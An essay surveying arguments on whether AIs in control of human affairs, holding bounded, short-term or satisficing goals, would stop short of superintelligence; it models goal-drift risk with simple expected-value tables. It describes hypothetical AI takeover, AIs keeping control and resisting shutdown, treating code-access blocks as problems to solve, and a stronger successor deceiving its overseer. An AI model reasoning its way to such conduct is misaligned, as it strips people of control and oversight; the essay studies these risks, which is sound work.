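# Would AI systems with limited, short-term or satisficing goals stop short of building superintelligence?

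## What is the question, and where did it come from?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Many writers on AI risk expect it to arrive soon after AI systems reach roughly human ability, with AI systems doing much of the work of building it. They reason that greater ability helps with almost any goal, so an AI that can make itself more capable will do so. But an AI might have little use for superintelligence if its goal is small, concerns only the next few hours, or can be met by a result that is merely good enough.

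The exception matters most if AI systems about as able as skilled people already decide the main course of events. They might have seized that position, or people might have handed it to them gradually by letting AI manage companies, armies and ministries. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses "disenfranchisement" to mean humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. AIs could plausibly gain this much control without being superintelligent. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, points out that an AI can copy itself, work without pause and decide faster than any person, and might outdo human politicians and chief executives through those advantages alone.

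Such AIs could then pursue self-improvement or leave their abilities roughly where they were. Self-improvement here means any step by which an AI makes itself or a successor more capable, from adding hardware to training a new system.

The line between human-level AI and superintelligence is blurry. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes four routes from one to the other: scaling up existing systems, finding new ways to build AI, joining many AIs into a collective, and having AI improve AI. It defines superintelligence as an AI more capable than large organisations of humans. On the collective route, no single AI has to get smarter. The report also estimates that better hardware (about 1.5 times a year), more investment (2.5 times) and better algorithms (3 times) together multiply usable computing power roughly tenfold each year. After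 ten years of that growth, every AI running today could be replaced by more copies than there are people on Earth. So AIs that meant to stay at human level would have to limit how many AIs are running as well as how capable each one becomes. Human companies currently drive this growth, and if AIs were in control and had no use for it, they might let it stop.

Saying that an AI "wants" something is shorthand throughout this debate. The arguments depend only on the AI acting as if it had goals and reasons, as the law professor Peter Salib notes in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024).

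### The standard argument

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could then do the same, leading to runaway improvement. He said much less about why a machine would do this.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro listed self-improvement among the "drives", or tendencies, that an advanced AI of any design will have "unless explicitly counteracted". In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot that picks whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. Its options include changing its own software or hardware, which affects everything it does afterwards, so finding a better algorithm once brings "better performance forever". Omohundro added in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that he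 had picked chess because it sounds harmless, and that the same logic holds for almost any simple goal.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the argument depends on the word "forever". Suppose an improvement uses up an amount *c* of whatever the AI values, then adds *g* a year for *T* years. It is worthwhile when *g* × *T* is greater than *c*. An upgrade that uses up a full year's output and adds one per cent to each later year takes a century to break even, so an AI planning for a million years should make it, but one planning for a decade should not.

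Omohundro also saw a danger for the AI in modifying itself. A change that subtly altered its goals would last, and the AI would then behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its future. He therefore expected AIs to study themselves closely before changing anything, but he did not expect them to hold back for long and was pessimistic about attempts to make them. If designers block access to the AI's code, it will treat the block as another problem to solve. If they give it a revulsion against changing itself, it may build a separate agent to do the computing it cannot do itself.

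The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general version in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discussed five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources. Critics dispute how widely the thesis applies, but it is still commonly used. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), for example, uses it to explain why people could not count on unplugging a superintelligence, since a shutdown would defeat almost any aim it might have.

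Bostrom heavily qualified the claim that any AI would make itself smarter, though people who cite him for it tend to leave this out. He wrote that the mental abilities worth having depend on the agent's goals and situation. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. Knowledge that will never change a decision is useless to an agent that does not value knowledge for its own sake. Thinking also takes time, storage and processing, and an agent may do better with less of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself there for life, and digests part of its own brain.

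He was confident only in what he called a special case that an agent would have a very strong reason to improve its own cognition. In that case, the agent's goals are "fairly unbounded" and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence and so gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. An AI with a modest goal does not meet the first condition.

In a footnote, Bostrom comes closer still to the situation of AIs in control, asking why an agent with no serious rivals might decline to develop a technology. It might foresee no use for the technology, discount the future too steeply for the investment to seem worthwhile, or fear that the technology would threaten its own stability. It would also have no fear of losing an arms race, which is one of the most common reasons humans press on. Bostrom was writing about a superintelligent agent, but these reasons don't depend on the agent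 being superintelligent. In the same paper, he also argues that even a tiny goal could keep a powerful agent gathering resources indefinitely if it didn't have to give up anything it cared about to get them, so he did not conclude that modest goals are safe.

For years the question of whether an AI would want to improve itself got little attention, perhaps because the debate was about how capable AI could become. Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, recall that around 2008 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group where Soares worked, was arguing with people who thought AI could never far exceed humans, or would change the world no faster than earlier technology had. The institute raised self-improvement in reply, as a way AI could far exceed humans. A commenter disputed this history, pointing out that the institute had once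 planned to build a self-improving AI itself. In 2024 Salib could find only one earlier academic paper, by the economist Joshua Gans, that formally examined whether an AI able to improve itself would have an incentive to do so.

### Three kinds of modest goal

"Modest" can mean at least three things here, and each interferes with the standard argument at a different point.

A **bounded goal** is one that finite resources can achieve in full, after which more resources add little or nothing. If the goal is to paint a garden fence, for example, more paint is useless once the fence is covered. In the arithmetic above, the yearly gain *g* drops to about zero when the job is done. With an open-ended goal, by contrast, more resources, time or ability always yield substantially more of what the agent values.

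A **myopic goal** concerns only what happens within a short period. A stallholder who cares only about today's takings will not spend the afternoon training an apprentice, however good the apprentice would be by next year. Here *T* is small, so an improvement must almost immediately make up for the resources it uses.

A **satisficer** accepts any option that reaches a set threshold, without looking for the best one. For example, someone who needs a flat under a certain rent and within half an hour of work might sign for the first that qualifies. A maximiser, by contrast, chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own measure. Satisficing is a way of choosing, and an agent can apply it to a goal of any size. A satisficer whose present methods already clear the threshold does not need to check whether *g* × *T* exceeds *c*.

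An agent can have any one of these traits without the others, as a few invented goals show.

| Goal | Bounded? | Myopic? | Satisficing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take as much money as possible before midnight | No | Yes | No |
| Give one painting the best possible chance of lasting a thousand years undamaged | Yes | No | No |
| Prefer more gardens without limit, but accept any plan that yields a thousand | No | No | Yes |
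| Paint the fence today, in any way that leaves no bare wood | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first of these goals is vast but short-term. An AI that had it would ignore a ten-year research programme but might do something drastic in the short time it has. Protecting the painting takes only a room and a guard at any given moment, but the protection has to last through a thousand years of possible fires, thefts and wars. A small but everlasting goal, such as preserving the painting for ever, is easy to mistake for a safe one. It would still be small at any given moment, but no finite stock of resources would ever complete it, so it would not be bounded under the definition above.

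### The argument for stopping

With these terms in place, the case that AIs in control would stop short of superintelligence runs as follows.

1. The AIs in control have bounded or myopic goals, or choose as satisficers do.
2. An AI of that sort gains too little from self-improvement to justify the cost and the risk.
3. The goals last. The AIs in control keep them, and so do any AIs that later take their place.
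4. No other party builds superintelligence instead, whether a group of people, an AI outside the ruling group or a dissenter within it.

If all four hold, AI control of human affairs stays at roughly human level. The argument depends on all of them, and the following sections examine each in turn.

The third premise has to hold for as long as the AIs stay in charge, so even a small yearly risk of failure adds up. If there is a one per cent chance each year that the goals of the AIs in control become open-ended, the chance that they are still modest after a century is about 37 per cent. The fourth premise concerns everyone other than the AIs with modest goals, so facts about those goals can't establish it alone. What people have deliberately done with AI so far is not encouraging on this point. *The Problem* cites board games and protein structure prediction as fields where AI spent little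 or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. Human developers pushed it past that level, and the AI's own goals played no part.

Salib also thinks that most AIs able to improve themselves would decline to, but his argument is different and easy to confuse with this one. He predicts that progress will level off for a time at around human ability, at least if the AIs have their way. His reason is goal drift, in which a successor does not share the goal of the AI that made it. An AI that cannot rule this out has the same grounds to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI. Goal drift makes self-improvement riskier even for a maximiser with an open-ended goal, whereas modest goals reduce what an AI would gain from it. Both might apply to the same AI, and either could be enough to stop it if its case for improving itself were weak.

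### Why the answer matters

People would probably stand a better chance against AIs of human ability than against a superintelligence. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), observes that less capable systems are easier to predict and correct, and less able to get and keep power. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment. Neither was writing about AIs that were already in charge and had chosen to stop improving, so applying their points to that case takes some extrapolation. It still seems reasonable to expect AI rulers with roughly human abilities to make mistakes that people could notice and exploit.

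But people would not regain control just because AI stopped at human level. If AIs were numerous and ran the armed forces and the economy, they could plausibly impose their will on people whenever they chose. Bales counts having that power as a form of domination, even if the AIs never use it. Salib considers the possible dangers from AI short of superintelligence comparable in scale to nuclear war or pandemics. Carlsmith chose not to assume superintelligence in his case for catastrophic risk, partly because an AI with one narrow skill, such as breaking into computers or designing viruses, could do enormous harm.

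An AI with a modest goal also has no reason to give up control. Omohundro remarked that a chess robot can't play chess once someone switches it off. Similarly, the AI looking after the painting has a reason to stay in charge of the building for the whole thousand years, even if it never wants to become more intelligent.

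## What does an AI gain and risk by becoming more capable?

An AI that makes itself more capable should get better at achieving its goal, as long as it keeps that goal. Omohundro expected AIs to worry about losing their goals but to improve themselves anyway. Whether self-improvement makes sense for an AI depends on how well it is already doing, how much better it would do after an upgrade, and how likely it is to lose its goal in the process. A model with three numbers shows how these trade off.

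### A break-even model

Suppose an AI has a bounded goal, such as the painted fence, and that success is worth 1 to it and failure 0. Call its chance of success without any improvement *p0* and its chance with the improvement *p1*. Call the chance of goal drift *d*, and assume for now that drift means total failure. Once the AI has improved itself, the fence gets its paint only if the successor keeps the goal and then achieves it, which has a probability of (1 − *d*) × *p1*. A maximiser will therefore improve itself only if

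(1 − *d*) × *p1* > *p0*

or, rearranged, if *d* is below 1 − *p0*/*p1*.

An AI with a 95 per cent chance of success can accept a drift risk of up to about 4.9 per cent for an upgrade that would raise that chance to 99.9 per cent. If its chance is already 99.9 per cent and the upgrade would raise it to 99.99 per cent, it can accept a drift risk of at most about 0.09 per cent, or one in 1,100.

An AI with an open-ended goal can accept a much higher risk of drift. Suppose it wants as many gardens as possible, and a successor that kept this goal would create a million for every one the AI could create alone. The upgrade is worth making even if the successor will almost certainly drift, because a two-in-a-million chance of a million gardens yields two gardens on average, which is better than one for sure. In general, if success after the upgrade is worth *V* times as much as success without it,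 the limit on *d* becomes 1 − *p0*/(*V* × *p1*).

| Goal | Chance of success now | Chance after upgrade | Value of success after upgrade | Highest acceptable drift risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, going well | 95% | 99.9% | 1 | 4.9% |
| Bounded, almost certain | 99.9% | 99.99% | 1 | 0.09% |
| Bounded, difficult | 30% | 90% | 1 | 67% |
| Open-ended, slow-growing value | 95% | 95% | 10 | 90% |
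| Open-ended, fast-growing value | 95% | 95% | 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

An AI with a bounded goal should never accept a risk of goal drift larger than its current chance of failing, because even a perfect successor can only raise the chance of success to 1. Controlling human affairs probably makes failure much less likely. An AI that can already call on supplies, workers and police will fail at few small tasks, so it has little to gain from an upgrade.

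But a bounded goal can still be difficult. An AI might give itself a 30 per cent chance of keeping a painting undamaged for a thousand years, and expect a successor to have a 90 per cent chance. It should then accept a drift risk of up to two in three. An AI that wants to cure a disease but doesn't know how would also have reason to accept some drift risk. Improvement is unattractive when the AI is already almost certain to achieve its goal, and many bounded goals don't meet that condition.

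The first two rows of the table could also describe one AI at different times. If each upgrade carried a 1 per cent drift risk, the AI would accept one that raised its chance of success from 95 to 99.9 per cent, then refuse one that raised it from 99.9 to 99.99. In this model, an AI with a bounded goal stops upgrading, at the latest, once its remaining chance of failure is smaller than the drift risk of the next upgrade. How capable it is by then depends on how hard the job was, so it won't necessarily stay exactly at human level.

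Treating drift as total failure is a harsh assumption. A successor with a different goal might still paint the fence, perhaps because that goal overlaps with the old one or because painting takes almost no effort. If a drifted successor would still do the job with probability *q*, the highest acceptable drift risk becomes (*p1* − *p0*)/(*p1* − *q*). For the AI in the first row, a *q* of 0.5 doubles the limit to about 9.8 per cent, and a *q* of 0.9 raises it to about 49 per cent. The assumption can also be too mild. A drifted successor might tear down fences that the AI has already painted, and an AI with a lot to lose from this should accept less risk than the table's limit.

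The model also leaves out the resources and time the upgrade requires, whether less cautious rivals might improve first, and anything else the AI cares about. It applies only to maximisers. Most importantly, it doesn't give a value for *d*.

### The AI's own alignment problem

Salib argues, in effect, that *d* is large, because the usual reasons for people to fear a highly capable AI also apply when its maker is another AI. Those reasons are instrumental convergence, the orthogonality thesis (that great ability can go with any goal), and the lack of any known way to make sure a new AI has the goals its maker intended. In Salib's illustration, an AI that wants paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect steel for it, and realises its mistake when the new system starts dismantling the first AI's hardware.

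That AI was careless because it gave its successor a different goal. Salib also considers a careful AI, which could train its successor on a copy of its own training objective, the formula that scored its behaviour during training. But if the formula credits each system only for the clips it makes itself, the successor becomes a stronger competitor for the same metal. The AI could instead tie both systems to a single shared score, or retrain itself to become the successor. Salib thinks even these approaches would fail, because the AI may not value what the formula measured.

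His reason is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that only coincided with reward during training. He cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers then gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys, including the useless ones, before opening the last chest. The paper-clip AI might similarly have learned to value bending metal into clips. A successor trained on the same formula could discover that casting clips is faster, and come to value casting. The successor would make more clips, but the first AI would regard it as a disaster because it values bending.

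The AI also cannot simply copy its real goal into another system. In present systems, whatever amounts to a goal is spread across billions of numerical parameters, which the AI would have to decipher before it could install the same goal elsewhere. People face much the same obstacle with the AIs they build, and Salib concludes that aligning a successor would be roughly as hard for an AI as aligning an AI is for people.

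Salib argues that whether an AI would act on this depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the danger and align a successor. If it recognises the danger before it can align a successor, it would stop improving itself until it had solved alignment. Salib thinks this order is by far the most likely, because recognising the danger takes only part of the knowledge that the other two abilities require. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, a small number can advance the state of the art in AI, and no one has solved alignment. He adds that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when he was writing, could explain the argument and apply it to AIs that build other AIs. But an AI that can explain the argument won't necessarily act on it. Many people who accept the argument have continued to build more capable AI, which Salib attributes partly to competition.

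The economist Gans, who examined the question before Salib, also concluded that an AI might hold back from improving itself. His models assumed that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower systems specialised in gathering power, and that it could not solve the alignment problem. Salib's argument is more general because it doesn't need either assumption, but it is less exact because he never puts a number on *d*.

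An AI that is already 99.9 per cent sure of achieving its bounded goal should refuse any upgrade with a risk of goal drift above about 0.1 per cent. It is hard to see how an AI could be sure the risk was that low for a mind it had never encountered. The argument is much weaker for an AI with an open-ended goal, at least if it must choose between upgrading now and never upgrading. Such an AI might accept even a 90 per cent chance of drift.

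An ambitious AI can also wait, so much of Salib's conclusion still holds. Suppose success after the upgrade is worth a million, and some years of research would cut the drift risk from 50 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected value then rises from about 500,000 to about 990,000, so a patient AI with no dangerous rivals should do the research first. Salib's pause is therefore reasonable even for very ambitious AIs, but they would spend it working hard on the alignment research that would let them resume upgrading. The fence painter has far less reason to do this research, because it could at most remove an already small chance of failing.

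However, if someone else solved the problem and *d* fell to zero, the model implies that even the fence painter should upgrade to gain the last fraction of a per cent. The only reason not to would be the cost of the upgrade.

### Improvements that leave the goal alone

Salib posted a shorter version of his paper online in 2023, and several readers objected that self-improvement needn't involve making a new mind. People improve themselves with medication and practice, and rarely end up with alien goals. An AI could move to faster processors with more memory, then add the equivalent of a calculator or a search engine, and each safe step would make it better at checking whether the next was safe. Others suggested that it could learn more about the world, run more copies of itself, or train narrow AIs to use as tools. One reader expected an AI to find enough such methods to take it well above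 human level.

These upgrades have a very small *d* in the break-even model, so even an AI with a modest goal should often accept them. If faster chips would raise the fence painter's chance of success from 95 to 96 per cent, they are worth having as long as the drift risk is below about 1 per cent.

Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk. He suggested that the relevant self-improvements are those that could plausibly change an AI's goals in ways it hadn't planned. This saves his claim by making it much narrower. An AI that refuses every upgrade likely to change its goals might still become superintelligent if the upgrades it accepts add up to enough. Salib doubts that they would, since he expects the safer methods to be less transformative. But the collective route to superintelligence, in which many AIs join together, might need no risky upgrades.

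Salib sees specific risks for an AI in making copies of itself. Large groups, such as companies and governments, often behave in ways their members never wanted. A copy may also be a rival. An AI that wants a fence painted can benefit from a copy's help, but one that wants to paint the fence itself has to compete with the copy. Salib expects the second kind of goal to be the norm, because training has to reward a system for what it does itself. An AI rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paper clip would learn very little.

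This doesn't seem decisive. If the system was the only painter in training, it would have scored just as well by valuing painted fences, whoever painted them, and by Salib's own account of misgeneralisation, training often doesn't separate such goals. One reader also suggested that, as a precaution, the AI could delete each copy once it had finished its task and forbid copies from copying themselves. That would leave little time for a group of copies to develop purposes of its own.

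Salib accepts that faster hardware carries relatively little risk for an AI, but he gives two reasons why the risk still matters. First, getting the hardware would require the AI to do many things in the physical world, perhaps including building a chip factory, and people might notice and stop it. This is no obstacle if AIs already run the chip factories. Second, he cites Bostrom's point that speed alone can change what a mind cares about. A simulated human brain running at enormous speed would find different ways of solving problems worthwhile, and would have trouble dealing with a world that seemed almost frozen. The same could happen to an AI. But doubling its processor speed seems unlikely to change what an AI cares about, and the AI could increase its speed gradually and check for changes as it went.

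Another reader proposed making every kind of change gradually and keeping backups, so that the AI could go back to an earlier version if its goals began to shift. Salib replied that a successor whose goals had shifted would not want to go back, because it would protect its new goals just as the original would have protected the old ones. The AI could leave its earlier version in charge of the decision, but then a weaker system would be supervising a stronger one that might be deceiving it, which is the position people are in now.

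The AI might also solve the alignment problem. Salib expects this to take longer than learning to build more capable systems, because few of the possible capable AIs share their maker's goals, and anyone looking for one that does will come across many dangerous ways of improving AI first. This argument is plausible, but it gives little indication of how long the gap will last. AIs in control of human affairs might put millions of copies to work on the problem for decades. Fear of drift looks like a good reason for them to delay the most radical upgrades, but not a good reason to expect that they will never make any.

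### Would an AI mind losing its goal?

In both Salib's argument and the break-even model, goal drift is a loss for the AI. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an AI would not be making a mistake by giving up its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, choosing suitable ways to reach one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing the ends themselves for good reasons. Instrumental convergence is a claim about means-rationality alone. They argue that an agent violates means-rationality by failing to take a necessary means to a goal it has. An agent that drops its goal no longer has that goal by the time it fails to achieve it, so it never neglects a goal it still has.

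In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic replied with a slightly simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic says that if Marian decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, whether or not she minds on the second day, because she still wants a blue wall and knows that her choice will prevent it.

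The disagreement is partly about whether an agent judges each future year by the goal it has now or by the goal it will have then. An agent that judges by its present goal will protect that goal. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that judges by its future goals would give itself trivially easy goals if it could.

Southan answered that the argument doesn't rest on either way of judging and isn't a prediction about what an AI will do. He accepts that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it and is usually rational. He claims only that means-rationality doesn't forbid abandoning a goal, and he allows that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons.

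So the paper establishes less about AI behaviour than one might expect. The critic seems right about any AI that uses its present goal to plan ahead, and an AI that can run a government or a chip factory presumably does so. If AIs were indifferent to drift in their goals, there would be less reason to hope that they would stop at human level, because fear of a successor with different goals would no longer restrain them. There would also be less reason to expect AIs with modest goals to keep those goals.

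### Does rationality alone favour more ability?

Several philosophers have recently asked how much of the standard argument follows from rationality alone, if we know nothing about what the AI wants.

Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that certain things would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. An AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to enhance its own mind first, because that would delay the milk. Some people reply that such drawbacks would be trivial for a very intelligent AI. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever the AI doesn't want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small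 is already assuming something about its desires.

He then imagines an AI with desires drawn at random. Before we learn what they are, we have no reason to expect the AI to like one outcome more than another. It is as likely to like an outcome more than average as less, and knowing how it feels about one outcome doesn't help us predict how it feels about the rest. In a single choice between two acts, such an AI is equally likely to prefer either. Rationality alone therefore doesn't make it more likely to upgrade itself than to carry on as it is.

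With three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. How an act with one certain result ranks depends entirely on how the AI feels about that result, so it is often the best or the worst option. An act with many possible results is seldom the best, because the AI's feelings about those results average out. The effect can be mild. In one of his examples, the three options have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He writes that cognitive enhancement "seems to leave more to chance", because the AI can't know what it will choose once it is cleverer. If so, this bias works slightly against self-improvement. He also finds that such an AI tends to protect its present desires, which gives some support to Salib's assumption that it would fear drift.

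One objection is that a single choice can't show the value of an upgrade, since an upgrade is meant to put the AI in a better position for later choices. Gallow also considers sequences of choices, where he finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices open later. He denies that this is a bias towards power or survival, though the biases may sometimes coincide.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the standard argument. He measures an agent's power by the range of results it can bring about, including gambles such as a 70 per cent chance of one outcome and a 30 per cent chance of another. He proves that if one position offers every gamble that another does and some extra ones, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra gambles extend the range in every direction,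 as more money or computing power might, the agent will choose that position with probability 1.

He applies this to self-improvement that lets an AI learn more from the evidence it already has. The AI could always ignore what it learned and act as it would have done before, so this kind of improvement never removes an option. The result is closely related to I. J. Good's theorem that free information never has negative value to an agent that maximises expected value. But such information may have no value, as in Bostrom's case of knowledge that never changes a decision.

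Tarsney also considers an agent that must risk a bad outcome to reach a more powerful position. This is very close to the break-even model, with the bad outcome in place of goal drift. If the new position extends the range of outcomes the agent can bring about in every direction, any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept a small enough risk. This includes agents with bounded goals, though they may accept only risks below a tenth of a per cent. An agent that could already guarantee its favourite outcome would accept no risk, because it would have nothing to gain.

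The proofs show that greater ability is attractive to an agent that is certain its goals will never change, so they don't contradict Salib, who is concerned with what happens when goals might change. Tarsney adds that real options usually involve trade-offs and often can't be ranked by power, which limits what his results can predict. He expects them to predict more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. AIs in control of human affairs may already be close to having such power, but if so, they may have less to gain from a further upgrade.

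Gallow and Tarsney both describe an agent whose goals are unknown. Gallow shows that self-improvement doesn't follow from rationality alone, and Tarsney shows that it nearly does if the improvement is free, safe and useful for any goal. If we suppose an AI wants something specific, such as a painted fence, we can ask directly whether an upgrade would help it get that, and reasoning about randomly chosen goals no longer matters much.

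Sharadin makes a more basic criticism in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. He argues that anyone who says greater ability "promotes" most goals needs an account of what promoting a goal is, and that neither available account supports the alarming conclusions people draw. The break-even model assumes that an upgrade promotes a goal by making it more likely to be achieved. That seems good enough for painting a fence, which an AI either completes or doesn't. It is less clearly right for a goal such as being a good neighbour, which an AI can't finish.

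### When the AI cares about other things too

An AI might see that an upgrade would help with its goal and still decide against it because of something else it values. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, allows for this by separating instrumental convergence into three claims, each stronger than the last. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they are likely to pursue them far enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He argues that people often defend the first claim and then assume the other two without argument.

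An agent with several goals may not seek power even if power would help it achieve many of them, because seeking it could conflict with the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In his view, the arguments for expecting AIs to seek power, including a family of mathematical theorems, don't show that AIs would lack similar scruples.

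Thorstad writes about the pursuit of power, but his distinction also applies to self-improvement. Let *s* be the harm the upgrade would do to the other things the AI values, on a scale where its main goal is worth 1. The upgrade is then worthwhile only if (1 − *d*) × *p1* − *s* is greater than *p0*. The AI with a 95 per cent chance of success can gain at most 0.049, even with no drift, so any scruple that weighs more than about a twentieth as much as the fence is enough to stop it. A scruple would have to weigh nearly as much as a million gardens to stop an AI that stands to gain that many. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for values that would in this way outweigh the harm of disempowering people, and he thinks that anyone who expects AIs to have such values needs to argue for it.

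Moral scruples may restrain AIs less once AIs are in charge, however. Robbing a bank or seizing a country harms others, so an AI that cares about them has an obvious reason not to do it. But if AIs already own the chip factories, making faster chips for themselves may not harm anyone in particular, so an AI with a conscience could improve itself a long way before it saw a moral reason to stop.

Having several goals can also give an AI more uses for greater ability. An AI that wants a painted fence and also wants to know how the universe began doesn't need a better mind to get the fence painted, but one would help it study the universe. If an AI had ten goals, and each had an independent one in ten chance of being open-ended, there would be about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them was. A single open-ended goal would make even a risky upgrade look worthwhile if the AI cared about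 that goal enough.

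## Would an AI with a limited goal stop once it had what it wanted?

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips. Even after it has made and counted them, its senses or memory might be faulty, and no evidence can reduce the probability of a mistake to exactly zero. Making more paperclips would reduce that probability slightly, so Bostrom expected the AI to carry on. It might also build a huge computer to work out whether it had failed in some obscure way. Bostrom wasn't reassured by the idea of telling the AI to stop once it was 95 per cent sure, because it might reach 95 per cent by a method that no person would think of. John Danaher, a legal scholar who summarised the argument for the IEET, a technology think tank, said he didn't know what to make of it. These possibilities may become likelier with a very capable AI, although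 they sound outlandish.

If Bostrom is right, even the fence painter never finishes, and the huge computer would be a step towards superintelligence. *Superintelligence 12*, a 2014 guide for a group reading the book, retells the case with ten paperclips and mentions possible exceptions. An AI that dislikes risk, plans over a short period or has a goal that takes few resources to achieve should gain less from investing in its own intelligence than from just doing the job.

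Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are more pessimistic. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they answer "probably not" for four reasons. One insatiable preference among many is enough to keep an AI wanting more. An AI can always become a little surer that it has succeeded. It may want to protect something until the end of time. And a goal that can be fully satisfied might still require the resources of a whole galaxy.

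They are writing about a superintelligence, which could gather more resources easily and fairly safely. An AI of human ability would take a bigger risk by creating a superintelligence, because it might lose its goal in the process.

### Never quite certain

If each count of the paperclips has a one in a thousand chance of missing an error, and the counts fail independently, the chance that an error goes unnoticed after three counts is at most one in a billion. A superintelligent successor might remove that remaining doubt, but even a one in a million risk that the successor's goals drift would be a thousand times larger.

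Whether the risk of goal drift stops the AI from building a successor depends on what the AI could lose. If it wants a million paperclips to exist, a successor whose goal has drifted might melt them down, so the AI should not build one. But if it only wants to have made a million paperclips at some point, no successor can undo that. Drift would then matter only in the one-in-a-billion case where the AI has failed, which is also the only case where a successor could help. Because that tiny probability applies equally to the risk and the benefit, it cancels out. Suppose that, if it had failed, the AI would have a 10 per cent chance of finding and fixing the mistake itself, and a successor with the same goal would have a 90 per cent chance. The AI should then accept a drift risk of up to about 89 per cent, however sure it is that it has already succeeded.

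Bostrom's argument works for an agent that has one goal, has nothing to lose and doesn't mind what it uses up to become more certain. Such an agent will pursue a one-in-a-billion gain because it has no other use for its time or resources. But if it cares about anything else, it will stop when continuing would sacrifice something it values at more than a billionth of its main goal. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 12* proposed the goal of making ten paperclips and then doing nothing, while letting the world go on as usual. Converting a continent into computers to recheck the count would clearly violate the requirement to let the world go on as usual. Specifying "as usual" precisely would be difficult, but even a rough version would give the AI a reason to stop.

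A deadline also makes an AI more likely to stop. An AI that wants a million paperclips to exist at midnight gains nothing by checking them at one in the morning, since by then it can't change the result.

### One endless want among many

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people fight for oxygen when they lack it but don't stockpile it once they have enough. The same people may also want to improve the world without limit, which makes their preferences as a whole insatiable. An AI with one unlimited goal among many would likewise devote all its spare resources to that goal.

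This explains well what happens when an agent can pursue its endless want without endangering anything else it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to people who have plenty of land but still destroy chimpanzee habitat, because they can take more without giving up what they have. An AI could likewise build more factories while keeping its fence painted. But an upgrade that might change the AI's goals could also stop it from keeping the fence painted, so the AI has to weigh one want against the other.

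Suppose an AI already has a painted fence, which it values at 1, and also wants as many gardens as possible. It has no gardens yet, but a successor that kept its goals would make a million. If a successor whose goals had drifted would provide neither the fence nor any gardens, the highest risk of drift the AI should accept depends on how much it values a garden.

| Value of one garden | Value of a million gardens | Highest acceptable drift risk |
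|---|---|---|
| A billionth of the fence | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| A millionth of the fence | 1 | 50% |
| A thousandth of the fence | 1,000 | 99.9% |

All three AIs are insatiable, but the first is almost as cautious as one that wants only the fence. It would stop being cautious if a successor could make a billion billion gardens, because together they would be worth a billion times as much to it as the fence. So a weak open-ended preference determines what the AI does when it expects to satisfy that preference on a large enough scale, and a superintelligence might well operate on that scale.

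However, an AI can always want more of something without the extra adding much value. Suppose every tenfold increase in the number of gardens is worth a thousandth as much as the fence. Going from one garden to a billion billion would be worth 0.018 of the fence's value, so the AI should refuse a drift risk above about 1.8 per cent to get them. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to assume that the unsatisfied want grows quickly and that the AI adds up its wants, but neither has to be true. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they describe the argument from sums as a simplification of a deeper claim about how planning works.

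If tiny preferences can affect what an AI does, that includes tiny preferences for leaving things alone. In the online discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, a commenter estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to less than one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. The commenter argued that with so little at stake, even a slight wish for people to survive would outweigh what the AI could gain by taking more resources. A mild dislike of being changed could likewise lead an AI to forgo a barely useful upgrade, just as Thorstad's scruples could.

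### Guarding something for ever

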